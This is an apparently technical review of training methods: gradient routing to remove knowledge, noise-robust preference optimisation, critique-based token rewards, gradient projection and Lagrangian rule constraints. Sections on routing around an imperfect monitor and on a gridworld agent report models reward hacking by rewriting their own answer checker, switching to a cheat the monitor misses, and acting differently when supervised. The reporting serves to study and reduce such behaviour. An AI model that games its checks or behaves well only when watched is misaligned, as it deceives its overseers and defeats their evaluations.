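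- One labelled "virology", with an input of 1 and a target of 1. The prediction is 0.6, so the signal (target minus prediction) is 0.4.
- One without a label, with an input of 0.5 and a target of 0.5. The prediction is 0.3 and the signal is 0.2.

In the virology example, the mask blocks the gradient at the general unit. The table gives the total change to each weight over the batch, before multiplying by the step size. The last column is for a later variant that masks the weight gradients directly.

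| Weight | No mask | Mask on the unit | Mask on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to general unit | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| General unit to output | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Input to removable unit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Removable unit to output | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Masking the unit stops the virology example from changing the weight into the general unit, but the example still changes the weight from that unit to the output. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) identifies this leak and prevents it by masking the weights. After training, a person sets the removable unit's weights to zero.

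A gate on the forward pass that set the general unit to zero for the virology example would instead lower the prediction from 0.6 to 0.2 and double the signal to 0.8. The removable unit would then have to learn everything about the example, including what the general unit had already learned.

Weights also adapt to the gates they train with. *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention* (2026) tests this by adding gates to a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. With the model's own layers frozen, trained gates gave a perplexity of 10.71 and random gates 42.26 (lower is better). The gap shrank as more layers were trained. In a much smaller model trained as a whole, the gap was only 2.2 per cent. A forward gate that a person sets could lose its effect in the same way.

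### Localising more than people labelled

Routing is useful mainly when people fail to label some of the unwanted data, since they could simply delete the data they did label. Cloud and colleagues argue that the labelled examples first build useful features in the removable part, and that related examples without labels then use those features. This reduces the error on the unlabelled examples and leaves less of a signal to build the same features elsewhere, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. In the small network above, if the removable unit already brings the prediction up to the target, an unlabelled virology example changes nothing.

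One gradient routing experiment trained a language model with 303 million parameters and routed the gradients for the word "California" to one position in its hidden values. Words such as "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that position, although no mask applied to them. Another experiment removed the topic of forests and trees from a small model of children's stories. When labels were missing, routing removed the topic better than deleting the labelled stories did, but performance on other stories fell in proportion to the amount of data routed.

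The drawback was easier to see in a 700-million-parameter model, where Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology. Deleting the removable part raised the loss by 1.69 on biology texts and by 1.94 on general text, so at first it damaged general ability more than knowledge of biology. They then trained the model briefly on general text to repair this, and on two biology texts to see how easily the knowledge returned. The remaining increases were 0.18 for biology and 0.03 for general text.

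Cloud and colleagues also applied routing to reinforcement learning. An agent on a small grid had to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. The reward distinguished the two only in supervised episodes, and the agent could see which episodes were supervised. Trained on ordinary rewards, it learned to avoid the ghost when supervised and seek it otherwise. Cloud and colleagues routed the two behaviours into separate modules and then used only the diamond module. With supervision for 5 per cent of squares, this performed about as well as the other methods did with six times as much supervision.

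### Missing labels and the cost in general ability

Shilov and colleagues tested their version, selective gradient masking, by trying to remove the knowledge of Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. When a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens (words or parts of words), had no labels, the model kept only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. This leakage was smaller in larger models, although the largest was still tiny by current standards.

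Selective masking also gates the forward pass. It switches off the removable weights for text confidently labelled as harmless, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.

A second experiment removed knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. The table gives the share of training compute that an ordinary model could have skipped while still matching each result. Ideally, this share is high for biology and low for everything else.

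| Method | Biology | Related sciences | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete biology articles | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Delete related sciences too | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Deleting articles improved general knowledge because the saved compute was used to train the model on other text. Masking removed slightly more knowledge of biology, but also moderately reduced knowledge of related sciences. Restoring the biology knowledge after masking took 350 steps of further training, compared with only 50 after a method that removes knowledge from a finished model. It also took 350 steps after deleting articles on both biology and the related sciences.

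Even before removal, the model was too weak at biology to serve as an expert version. An ordinary model could have matched its performance on biology with 85 per cent less compute. With looser masks, an ordinary model could have matched it with 30 per cent less compute before removal and 88 per cent less after.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave each sensitive subject its own small module and tested the method on models with up to 5 billion parameters. Each module trains on text about its subject, and also on some randomly chosen batches of general text so that general performance depends less on which modules are switched on. Text about a sensitive subject can also change the shared weights, but only in a chosen fraction of its batches. In a test on children's stories, raising this fraction from 0 to 1 improved general performance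 from 0.90 to 0.97 of an ordinary model's, measured in equivalent training compute, but it also raised performance on topics meant to be removed from 0.69 to 0.89.

Roland and colleagues then hid half of the labels in a test with a 400-million-parameter model. Performance on the sensitive subjects was 0.60 after they removed the modules, compared with 0.85 for deleting the labelled text. General performance was 0.96 with the modules removed and 0.99 with the text deleted. They used smaller modules in this test because the original design did not work well.

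Their modules also allow some control after training. Gradually scaling a module's output from 0 to 1 restores the network's knowledge of that module's subject without changing general performance. The scaling factor resembles DeepCTRL's α, but it controls access to knowledge instead of how closely the network follows a rule. DeepCTRL can take a rule such as "risk should rise with blood pressure", whereas a routing label only specifies where in the network to put what it learns from an example.

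### Routing around an imperfect monitor

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) applied gradient routing to reward hacking, where a model earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. Its method, GRAFT, adds two small sets of weights to a language model, one of them removable. GRAFT trains only the removable set on answers that a monitor flags as cheating, and trains both sets on all other answers.

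The main task was to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model also returned the program that checks its answer, so it could cheat by changing the program. The monitor recognised only one kind of cheating, which was to replace the check with one that always passes. When Ward and colleagues penalised flagged answers, a model with 8 billion parameters stopped cheating in this way, but in about 26 per cent of answers it removed the requirement to use each number once.

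With GRAFT, cheating of all kinds fell to 1.6 per cent after removal, below the starting model's 4.7 per cent. The share of problems the model solved was also about 16 percentage points higher than at the start. When both sets learned from every answer and Ward and colleagues then removed one of them, the model still cheated about 22 per cent of the time, so removal alone does not explain the result. But when only half of the problems allowed cheating, a special prompt used during training and dropped afterwards did as well as GRAFT.

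The Adam training algorithm can partly cancel a mask that shrinks the gradient, because it rescales each step. Ward and colleagues avoid this by measuring the gradient's size before applying the mask.

### When the labels or the rule are wrong

A wrong rule in DeepCTRL does the most harm at high α, and a user who notices the error can lower α. Wrong training labels mislead the data encoder, so they do the most harm at low α and make a good rule more useful. If a rule holds for older patients but not for younger ones, no single α suits both groups. A user could set α separately for each group, but would need to know where the rule fails.

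Missed cases and false alarms cause different problems for routing. A harmless example with the wrong label trains only the removable part of the model, so the model loses what it learned from that example when that part is deleted. Shilov and colleagues varied both kinds of error in the Spanish experiment. When the labels missed some of the Spanish, masking removed more of it in most cases than deleting the labelled text before training, but performance on English was usually worse. When the labels caught all the Spanish, deleting the text worked just as well at removing it.

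Most tests with missing labels removed them at random. Random omissions are easier to handle than the systematic errors people and monitors tend to make, because the labelled examples resemble the missed ones. Ward and colleagues used monitors with consistent blind spots, but in their main experiment the model found the detectable cheat first and training gave it little incentive to find others, so there were few undetected cases to absorb. Undetected cheating occurred in some of their six smaller tasks, and GRAFT reduced it there too.

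The evidence is mixed on whether absorption is the reason. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled Spanish mainly changed the removable weights. Ward and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in their small tasks and did not find a strong one.

Routing can also fail when the labels are correct. In one version of a sorting task, the model cheated on every problem, including those where cheating earned no reward, so it had no honest answers to learn from. Masking could not fix this because it did not change the rewards. A reward penalty did slightly better because it created an incentive to try sorting the list.

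## Turning preferences and written criticism into gradients for language models

Gradient masks control where a network stores what it learns, but they don't indicate which of two answers is better. People usually give language models this information by comparing answers or writing comments on them. A comparison or comment has no gradient, so a training method first has to turn it into numbers.

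### From a comparison to a gradient

Suppose a person reads two answers to a question about insulin and picks the first. Most methods use the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, which assumes that every answer has a hidden quality score, called its reward. The probability of the person's choice is then $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $r_w$ is the reward of the chosen answer, $r_l$ is the reward of the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function.

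One approach trains a separate network, the reward model, to score answers so that people's recorded choices are as probable as possible. The language model then writes new answers, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to the reference model, a frozen copy made before reinforcement learning, because the scores are reliable only for answers similar to the ones people compared.

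Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. Under that penalty, the best possible language model π has a fixed relation to the reward:

$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \text{a constant for each question}$$

Here β is the strength of the penalty. The constant cancels in the difference between two rewards, so the language model's own probabilities imply a margin m between the two answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains that margin on the comparisons:

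$$m = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}, \qquad L = -\log \sigma(m)$$

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that this loss has an exact gradient, whereas the older approach has to estimate one by sampling answers and scoring them. The gradient is

$$\nabla L = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l)\big]$$

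Moving against this slope raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The factor σ(−m) weights the comparison. It equals 1 − p, where p = σ(m) is the model's implied probability of the human's choice, so the weight is again the target, 1, minus the prediction.

| Implied margin m | Implied probability of the human's choice | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
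| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Training normally starts from the reference model, so every comparison begins with a margin of 0. With β at 0.1, reaching a margin of 2 requires a change of 20 in log-probability, or a factor of about 485 million. Spread evenly over a chosen answer of 200 tokens, this change makes each token about 10 per cent more likely.

The weight is important in practice. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without it can make the language model degenerate.

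### Mislabelled comparisons

The weight depends on how far the model's prediction is from the label, whether or not the label is right. Suppose the model favours the better answer by a margin of 2. A correct label then gets a weight of 0.12, and a wrong one gets 0.88. If 20 per cent of the labels at this margin are wrong, they receive about 65 per cent of the total weight.

If the model cannot distinguish the flipped comparisons from the others, it settles at a probability of 0.8 for the better answer and so still ranks it higher. But a large model can memorise individual comparisons. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *PORT* that flipped labels increasingly dominate the gradient late in training, when the model already separates most correct pairs, and that models trained with DPO tend to memorise them.

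Flipped labels seem to be common. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite earlier findings of more than 25 per cent noise in HH-RLHF, a widely used collection of comparisons from Anthropic. They analyse short training runs in which the model chooses between two one-token responses. In this setting, random flips do little harm if the two kinds of example are well separated and numerous enough. With less separation or more noise, training needs many more examples.

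*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also found some tolerance of label noise. The same scaling trend held when 33.6 per cent of 300,000 labels differed from their noiseless versions, although the fit was slightly looser. Those labels came from the Bradley–Terry model, which makes errors most likely on pairs of nearly equal quality, where they do the least harm.

### Correcting for flipped labels

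The simplest correction assumes that a share c of the labels are wrong and lowers the target for the chosen answer from 1 to 1 − c. This is conservative DPO (cDPO), another case of a blended label. Robust DPO (rDPO) instead subtracts the expected contribution of the flipped labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its loss as

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-c)\,L(y_w, y_l) - c\,L(y_l, y_w)}{1-2c}$$

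where the second term is the DPO loss with the two answers swapped. A little algebra turns the weight 1 − p into 1 − p + c/(1 − 2c). The table applies both corrections to a model with a margin of 2 for the better answer, when 20 per cent of labels are flipped and c is 0.2. The first two columns of numbers give the push towards the answer that the label favours.

| Method | Correct label | Flipped label | Average push towards the better answer |
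|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.12 | 0.88 | −0.08 |
| cDPO | −0.08 | 0.68 | −0.20 |
| rDPO | 0.45 | 1.21 | +0.12 |

cDPO holds the model back from large margins, which limits memorisation. The average push under rDPO is exactly what DPO would give with clean labels. But rDPO achieves this by raising the weight of every comparison, including the flipped ones, and relies on errors cancelling across many similar pairs. It also needs the right value of c. The guide puts most real noise between 5 and 20 per cent, which is below the reported figure for HH-RLHF.

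*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) proves that a flipped comparison keeps some influence under DPO, cDPO and rDPO, however strongly the model's prediction contradicts it. The same holds for Dr. DPO, even though it gives less weight to pairs with a high loss. The paper's own method, Hölder-DPO, multiplies a pair's influence by $p^\gamma$, where p is the probability the model assigns to the recorded preference, so the factor goes to zero as p does. With the default γ of 2, the weights at a margin of 2 become 0.09 for a correct label and 0.01 for a flipped one.

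However, a correct label gets the same 0.01 when the model is confidently wrong, even though the model has the most to learn from those comparisons. The method therefore depends on the model being mostly right.

In a test with 40 per cent of labels flipped, Fujisawa and colleagues trained two models on multilingual conversations and had GPT-4 judge the answers. The 8-billion-parameter model's win rate was 58.0 per cent with DPO, 57.4 with rDPO, 60.6 with Dr. DPO and 63.1 with Hölder-DPO. The four methods ranked in the same order for the 12-billion-parameter model.

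The trained model can also estimate the share of wrong labels, which came to about 25 per cent for HH-RLHF. That figure could be too low, because the same setting gave only 24 per cent in a test on film reviews where the true share was 40. On a cleaned version of HH-RLHF, however, the estimates were nearly exact. Removing the suspicious pairs improved every method, and plain DPO on the cleaned data did better than Hölder-DPO on the original data. Often both answers in a removed pair gave information that the model should have refused to give, so the raters had no good answer to choose, and many of these pairs were not simple misclicks.

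*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) allows for unclear cases by sorting comparisons into clean, flipped and tied. It compares each pair's margin with a running average. A high margin counts as evidence that the label is right, and a low margin suggests that it is flipped. A margin near the average suggests that neither answer is clearly better. The loss mixes ordinary DPO, DPO with the answers swapped and a term that shrinks the margin. The table shows win rates against a model trained by DPO on the original labels.

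| Method | Approach | 5% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ-PO | Sets a target margin for each pair | 51.9% | 31.3% |
| Dr. DPO | Reduces the weight of high-loss pairs | 51.3% | 33.8% |
| RE-PO | Weighs each label against its reverse | 46.9% | 38.8% |
| ROPO | Filters pairs and uses a noise-aware loss | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| PLC-DPO | Sorts pairs into clean, flipped and tied | 66.9% | 61.9% |

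At 30 per cent, three methods designed for unreliable labels fell well below 50 per cent. These results come from single runs on 80 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. PLC-DPO averaged 60.5 per cent over 57 combinations of dataset, model and test, and the next-best method averaged 55.5 per cent.

Using the model's own margins to correct its labels can reinforce its early mistakes, so Cho and colleagues start with ordinary DPO. Removing this warm-up and the related confidence check lowered the average win rate on four tests from 59.0 to 48.9 per cent. With only 5 per cent of labels flipped, the method put about 27 per cent of its weight on "flipped". Some of the original labels may already have been wrong, but comparing pairs with the average will also make some look suspicious in a perfect dataset.

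Zhu and colleagues' method, PORT, corrects individual tokens, because a rejected answer may contain sound reasoning and a chosen one may contain errors. It ranks all token probabilities in a batch, then reduces the weight at positions where the rejected answer's token ranks above the chosen answer's. After training on HH-RLHF, raising the share of flipped labels from 20 to 40 per cent lowered the rate of safe answers from 0.45 to 0.38 with DPO, but only from 0.56 to 0.53 with PORT.

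At the published settings, every token weight in PORT lies between 1.11 and 2.02, so the method also enlarges the whole margin, much as a higher β would. This may explain part of PORT's results. A DPO run with β raised by half would show how much it contributes.

Strong corrections can reduce performance when labels are good. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tested models that write reward functions for prioritising health workers' calls. Its strongest correction raised the average reward from 400 to 499 under high noise, but lowered it from 877 to 781 without noise.

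### When raters share a mistake

These tests mostly used randomly flipped labels or errors in comparing answers of similar quality. Cho and colleagues note that real labels also reflect superficial cues such as length and confident wording. Suppose 70 per cent of raters prefer a confident wrong answer about insulin doses to a hesitant correct one. DPO then settles at a probability of 0.7 for the wrong answer, and it will probably favour confident wording in other answers too.

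The corrections could make this worse. The 30 per cent of comparisons in which the rater was right now look like errors, so Hölder-DPO would give them less weight and PLC-DPO might reverse them. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the margin can be misleading when the trained model and the reference model share systematic errors.

An automatic judge with the same preferences would not reveal the problem. Cho and colleagues used a reward model as their main judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare some of the answers. On the AlpacaEval 2 questions, PLC-DPO's lead over ROPO was 2.4 points with the reward model and 0.25 with Claude, which judged a smaller sample. On the 80-question set, the lead was five to six points with either judge.

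### From a critique to token rewards

A comparison identifies the better answer but not the words that made it better. A written critique often does. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TEXT2GRAD*, turn critiques into rewards for individual tokens in four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads a question and an answer, reasons about the answer's quality, writes a short critique and quotes the good and poor spans (phrases or lines) that the critique supports.
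2. A smaller model with 8 billion parameters learns to produce the same kind of critique and span lists. This is the reward model.
3. The language model being trained writes a new answer, and the reward model criticises it. A program finds the quoted spans in the answer and gives each token in a good span a reward δ of +1, each token in a poor span −1 and all others 0.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the language model with these rewards and a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

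In one example, the answer summarizes a post by someone with an unpublished novel. The critique is that the summary leaves out the worry that a publisher may reject the novel. The good span is "200 page unpublished novel", and the poor spans are "first time author" and "finding a good editor".

The basic update direction is

$$g = \sum_t \delta_t\, \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is token t of the answer and x is the question. Tokens in good spans become more likely and those in poor spans less likely. The δ values resemble a gradient mask that can also reverse the gradient. Wang and colleagues call g a natural language gradient, but nothing differentiates the critique itself. It only determines where the +1s and −1s go.

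The actual update is less local than this formula because it uses PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that also credits each token with part of the rewards that come after it. With a typical discount of 0.95 per token, a −1 still counts as −0.36 for the token 20 places earlier. This is reasonable because an early choice of words can lead to a later error, but it also partly penalizes harmless words before a poor span.

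Wang and colleagues tested Text2Grad on summaries of Reddit posts, Python programs and open questions. ROUGE-L measures overlap with human-written summaries. The code score is the share of problems solved on the first attempt, averaged over four tests, and AlpacaEval 2 gives a win rate. "PPO" here means training with one reward for the whole answer.

| Method | Summaries (ROUGE-L) | Code | Questions (AlpacaEval 2) |
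|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.195 | 61.1% | 22.6% |
| DPO | 0.224 | 61.0% | 32.6% |
| PPO | 0.262 | 62.5% | 32.4% |
| Text2Grad without reasoning or critiques | 0.275 | 59.2% | 28.6% |
| Text2Grad | 0.291 | 66.1% | 34.7% |

The code results are the most convincing because unit tests, rather than a language model, check whether each program works. Each training step took 9 to 11 per cent longer than with PPO.

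### Critiques attached to the wrong words

The version in which GPT-4o marks the spans directly, without reasoning or critiques, scored about two points below the starting model on code, so badly placed rewards can be worse than no training. In the full version, GPT-4o agreed with the reward model on 84 per cent of the code tokens that the reward model marked as poor, compared with 75 per cent without critiques.

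Labelling more tokens did not make up for labelling them less precisely. The standard method labels about 30 per cent of the tokens in each summary. Labelling about 70 per cent, many of them function words, gave a ROUGE-L of 0.196, almost the same as the starting model. Giving extra weight to nouns and verbs, or to the first tokens of each span, did worse than equal rewards. Dense labelling changes both the number and the quality of the marked tokens, so moving the usual spans to random places would be a cleaner test of whether their position matters.

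The reward model is much less accurate on open questions. GPT-4o marked only 46 per cent of the tokens that the reward model marked as poor, and the reward model marked only 22 per cent of those that GPT-4o did. Yet human annotators approved 82 per cent of its annotations on these questions, and 94 per cent on code. One reason for the gap may be that approving a plausible annotation is easier than marking the same words independently. Code is also easier to criticise, and GPT-4o was given the test results when it wrote the code critiques.

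Using GPT-4o as the critic instead of people did not obviously hurt the summaries. Wang and colleagues reported a ROUGE-L of 0.291 with spans derived from GPT-4o's feedback and 0.286 with spans derived from human feedback. But the reward model learns only from GPT-4o's critiques, so it will tend to miss whatever GPT-4o misses.

### Learning from a revised answer

Another way to use a critique is to have the model revise its answer and then train it on the revision. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called DITTO. The model writes a draft, and a judge scores it and writes feedback. The same model then writes a second answer with the feedback in its prompt, and the judge scores that too.

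DITTO groups the drafts and revisions for one question, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose two drafts score 2 and 4 and their revisions score 6 and 8. The average is 5 and the standard deviation is 2.24, so the training signals are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Training then makes the good revisions more likely when the model sees the question without the feedback. If bad feedback leads to a worse revision, that revision gets a low score and becomes less likely, assuming the score is sound. A second loss trains the model to make better use of feedback in the prompt.

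Sun and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on ten tasks related to simulating people, such as negotiating, playing a character or predicting a pupil's mistake. The average score was 0.533 before training, 0.678 with GRPO and 0.726 with DITTO. GRPO uses the same kind of group comparison as DITTO but without written feedback. DITTO did better than GRPO on eight tasks. Many scores come from samples of 100 examples, so small differences on single tasks are unreliable. If both methods used the same number of drafts, DITTO also trained on twice as many answers.

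GPT-5-nano was usually the judge in both training and testing, so DITTO could have learned to write answers that this judge scores highly. But three of its largest gains over GRPO, of 11 to 14 points, came on tasks with fixed correct answers, where learning a judge's preferences would not help. Sun and colleagues argue that DITTO did more than copy a stronger model, since it outscored GPT-5-nano itself on nine of the ten tasks.

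A single score can hide a decline on one criterion. In the negotiation task, where one criterion is keeping private information secret, the model trained with GRPO got worse at this during training even as its overall score rose. The model trained with DITTO, whose written feedback covers each criterion separately, largely avoided the decline.

Several related methods also move written feedback into the weights:

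- Imitation learning from language feedback (ILF) trains on revised answers as if they were correct examples. In the Text2Grad experiments, it reached 0.259 on summaries and 62.3 per cent on code, close to PPO.
- Experiential RL (ERL) also imitates revisions, but keeps only the successful ones.
- RLTF-SD imitates revisions too, with more weight on those that score well.
- SDPO is a form of distillation in which the teacher is the same model with the feedback in its prompt.

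Sun and colleagues compared DITTO with versions of the last three methods on the negotiation task. SDPO collapsed on most criteria other than secrecy, and adding GRPO helped but still left it behind DITTO. ERL also did worse than DITTO, perhaps because it does not adjust for noisy scores. Sun and colleagues adapted these methods themselves, and the original methods mostly targeted problems with checkable answers.

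A model trained with DITTO does not retain everything it can use when feedback is in the prompt. Throughout training, answers written with the feedback in the prompt scored higher than answers without it, and the gap grew. The second loss, which trains the model to revise well, probably caused part of this growth. Some feedback also cannot carry over to a first attempt. In one negotiation, the feedback was that the buyer would accept only a simple cash deal, which the seller could not have known beforehand. After 100 training steps, the model negotiated better in that scenario but still failed to sell at its minimum price of $17.30.

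### Textual gradients

Some methods described in terms of "gradients" don't change any weights. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving AI systems, separates changes to a model's weights from changes to the material around it, such as instructions, stored notes and program code. TextGrad adapts backpropagation to written feedback, so its "gradient" is a written suggestion for improvement. GEPA uses records of a system's runs to propose new instructions, and tests them before keeping them.

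Given the critique of the novel summary, such a method might add "mention the writer's main worry" to the prompt, whereas Text2Grad would make the phrases in the poor spans less likely. People can read the added instruction, delete it if it is wrong and use it with a model whose weights they cannot access. But the instruction works only while it is in the prompt, where it takes up space.

The two approaches can also be combined. SEAL, another system in the survey, has a model write its own training material and then fine-tunes the model's weights on it.

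Wang and colleagues compared training a model on feedback with using feedback only when the model writes. The starting model's ROUGE-L score rose from 0.195 to 0.225 when it reflected on feedback and revised its summaries. Text2Grad, which trains on feedback, reached 0.291 without any feedback in the prompt.

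## What can be guaranteed

Text2Grad and DITTO raised average scores, but neither has a proof that the trained model will follow a given critique in its next answer. Some methods for rules do have proofs. These apply at different moments, and a guarantee about one moment often implies little about the next.

### When a guarantee holds

At the start of training, KBANN's network gives the same answers as its rules if the initial weights are large enough, but the first update can change that.

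Other results hold at each update but don't determine where training ends up. The two propositions by Das and colleagues give the direction of the advice signal and of the combined signal. The formula by Hu and colleagues gives the best teacher for the current student. Selective gradient masking keeps a labelled example from changing the weights that its mask protects.

A stationary point is a setting of the weights where the average signal is zero, so training stops. With a blended label, the prediction at a stationary point equals the average target if the network can fit each group of articles separately. A rule penalty of zero means the network satisfies the rule on its training inputs, though perhaps only vacuously. Training may never reach a stationary point, and neither result covers new inputs.

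The strongest guarantee covers every output. Hu and colleagues' formula provides it for a rule without exceptions, but only if the program also applies the formula at prediction time. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for constraining a network's outputs and gives ordinary penalties the lowest rating, no guarantee.

A formal verifier can also check a network after training. Flinkow and colleagues used one on pictures of clothing to test a rule that any mistake should stay within the right broad class, such as footwear. The verifier confirmed the rule for 97.4 per cent of test cases after training with their loss, and for 31.0 per cent with an older loss, DL2. Each confirmation covers only one image and small changes to it, so an image unlike the tested ones has no guarantee.

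### When data and advice conflict

Suppose a network has two weights. Moving them in the direction (1, 0) lowers the data loss fastest, and moving them in the direction (−1.5, 0.5) lowers the advice loss fastest. For a small step, each loss falls by the step size times the dot product of its own direction and the actual move. (The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results.)

The dot product of these two directions is −1.5. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) calls two gradients conflicting when their dot product is negative. Adding the directions gives (−0.5, 0.5), which lowers the advice loss but raises the data loss.

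Projection removes the conflicting part. To protect the data loss, it replaces the advice direction a with the nearest direction whose dot product with the data direction d is zero:

$$a' = a - \frac{a \cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert^2}\, d$$

Here a′ is (0, 0.5), and adding the data direction gives (1, 0.5). Protecting the advice loss works the same way with the roles reversed. The table gives the change in each loss divided by the step size.

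| Update | Direction | Data loss | Advice loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (−0.5, 0.5) | +0.50 | −1.00 |
| Protect the data | (1, 0.5) | −1.00 | +1.25 |
| Protect the advice | (−1.4, 0.8) | +1.40 | −2.50 |
| Project both | (0.1, 0.8) | −0.10 | −0.25 |

Projecting only one direction protects one loss but can raise the other, so someone has to decide which source to protect. PCGrad, the method by Yu and colleagues, projects both directions before adding them. With two sources, this never raises either loss for a small enough step, but progress can be slow. In the example, the plain sum lowers the combined loss by 0.50 and PCGrad lowers it by only 0.35, while protecting the data raises it by 0.25.

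Yu and colleagues prove that, with two convex (bowl-shaped) losses and a small enough step, PCGrad converges either to the lowest combined loss or to a point where the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. They consider the second outcome unlikely in practice because gradients from small batches are noisy.

For advice about a single article, however, the advice and data gradients normally point in exactly opposite directions when they conflict. If the network has one output and the rule contradicts the label, both gradients are multiples of the same list of slopes, with opposite signs. Protecting the data then removes the advice completely, and PCGrad removes both signals, so the network learns nothing from the article. With a blended label, the output would at least settle at α. Larger batches and additional labels make the conflict less extreme, but protecting the data still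 weakens advice most where the advice could correct a wrong label.

All of these results are first-order, meaning that they assume each loss is linear. If the data loss has an upward curvature of 10 in every direction, the update (1, 0.5) still lowers it by 0.04 at a step size of 0.1, but raises it by 0.05 at a step size of 0.2. Adam's rescaling can also turn a projected update back towards the direction that the projection removed.

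Later work has not removed these conditions. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) observes that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step, which makes its convergence hard to analyse. *Conflict-Aware Harmonized Rotational Gradient for Multiscale Kinetic Regimes* (2026) proves that a newer method converges even when the losses are not convex. But the proof assumes that every source's gradient always has a positive component along a shared direction, which rules out gradients that point in exactly opposite directions.

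### Choosing what to protect

*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) protects a language model's safety training when a customer fine-tunes the model on data that may contain harmful examples. It computes a safety gradient from 100 trusted examples and projects the customer's gradient whenever the two gradients conflict.

When 25 per cent of the data was harmful, an automatic judge flagged 4.2 per cent of the model's answers to harmful prompts as unsafe. The figure was 53.8 per cent without a defence, 37.5 per cent when the trusted examples were simply mixed into the data, and 44.5 per cent with a method that alternates between the two sets. Accuracy on the customer's task stayed at about 94 per cent in every case.

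Projection may not explain most of this difference. At that share of harmful data, the cosine between the two gradients was only −0.05, so on average projection would remove a component about 5 per cent as long as the customer's gradient. SafeGrad also trains the model to match the original model's full output probabilities on the trusted examples, which may have contributed more.

In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) protect general ability from safety training. They compute gradients on small sets of general tasks and remove every part of the safety gradient that lies along those gradients, including parts that would have helped. With two stages of safety training, the average gain across their safety and ability tests rose from 34.0 to 42.7 per cent for one model and from 19.7 to 33.0 per cent for another. They state that their guarantee is first-order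 and covers only the general tasks they chose.

Either choice can be reasonable, but the projection formula cannot determine which source is right. In the diabetes example, protecting the labels would also protect the annotator's mistakes about teenagers. Protecting the obesity rule would stop correct labels from fixing the rule's mistakes about children on insulin.

### Raising a rule's weight until the network obeys

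Lagrangian training treats a rule as a condition to meet while minimising the data loss. Let v be the average amount by which the network breaks the rule, with a negative value if it does more than the rule requires. Training alternates between two updates:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla\big(L_{\text{data}} + \lambda v\big), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\ \lambda + s\,v)$$

The first update changes the network's weights w with step size η. The second update changes the rule's weight λ with step size s, so λ rises while the network breaks the rule and falls when the network satisfies it by a margin.

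In one example, the network cannot tell apart the articles in a group, 30 per cent of which are labelled type 2. A rule requires the predicted probability of type 2 to be at least 0.6. There are only two labels, s is 2, and the network trains fully before each change to λ.

| Round | λ | Probability of type 2 | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
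| 4 | 1.05 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Limit | 1.25 | 0.60 | 0 |

The person does not have to choose λ but has to trust the rule, because λ keeps rising until the network satisfies it, even if the rule is wrong. With a fixed α, enough contrary labels can outweigh a wrong rule. If no network can satisfy the rule, λ grows without limit. A large final λ is therefore a useful warning that the rule conflicts with the data.

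For convex problems, under mild conditions, some value of λ leads to the lowest data loss that the rule allows. Neural network training is not convex, so such a λ may not exist. Suppose, for example, that a network has three possible settings.

| Setting | Data loss | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 |
| C | 0.8 | −0.3 |

B is the best setting that obeys the rule. But A has the lowest total loss when λ is below 1, and C has the lowest when λ is above 1. At λ = 1, A and C tie at 0.5, while B has 0.6. Training can therefore switch back and forth between A and C without choosing B. Real networks can also get stuck before they minimise the total loss, whatever the value of λ.

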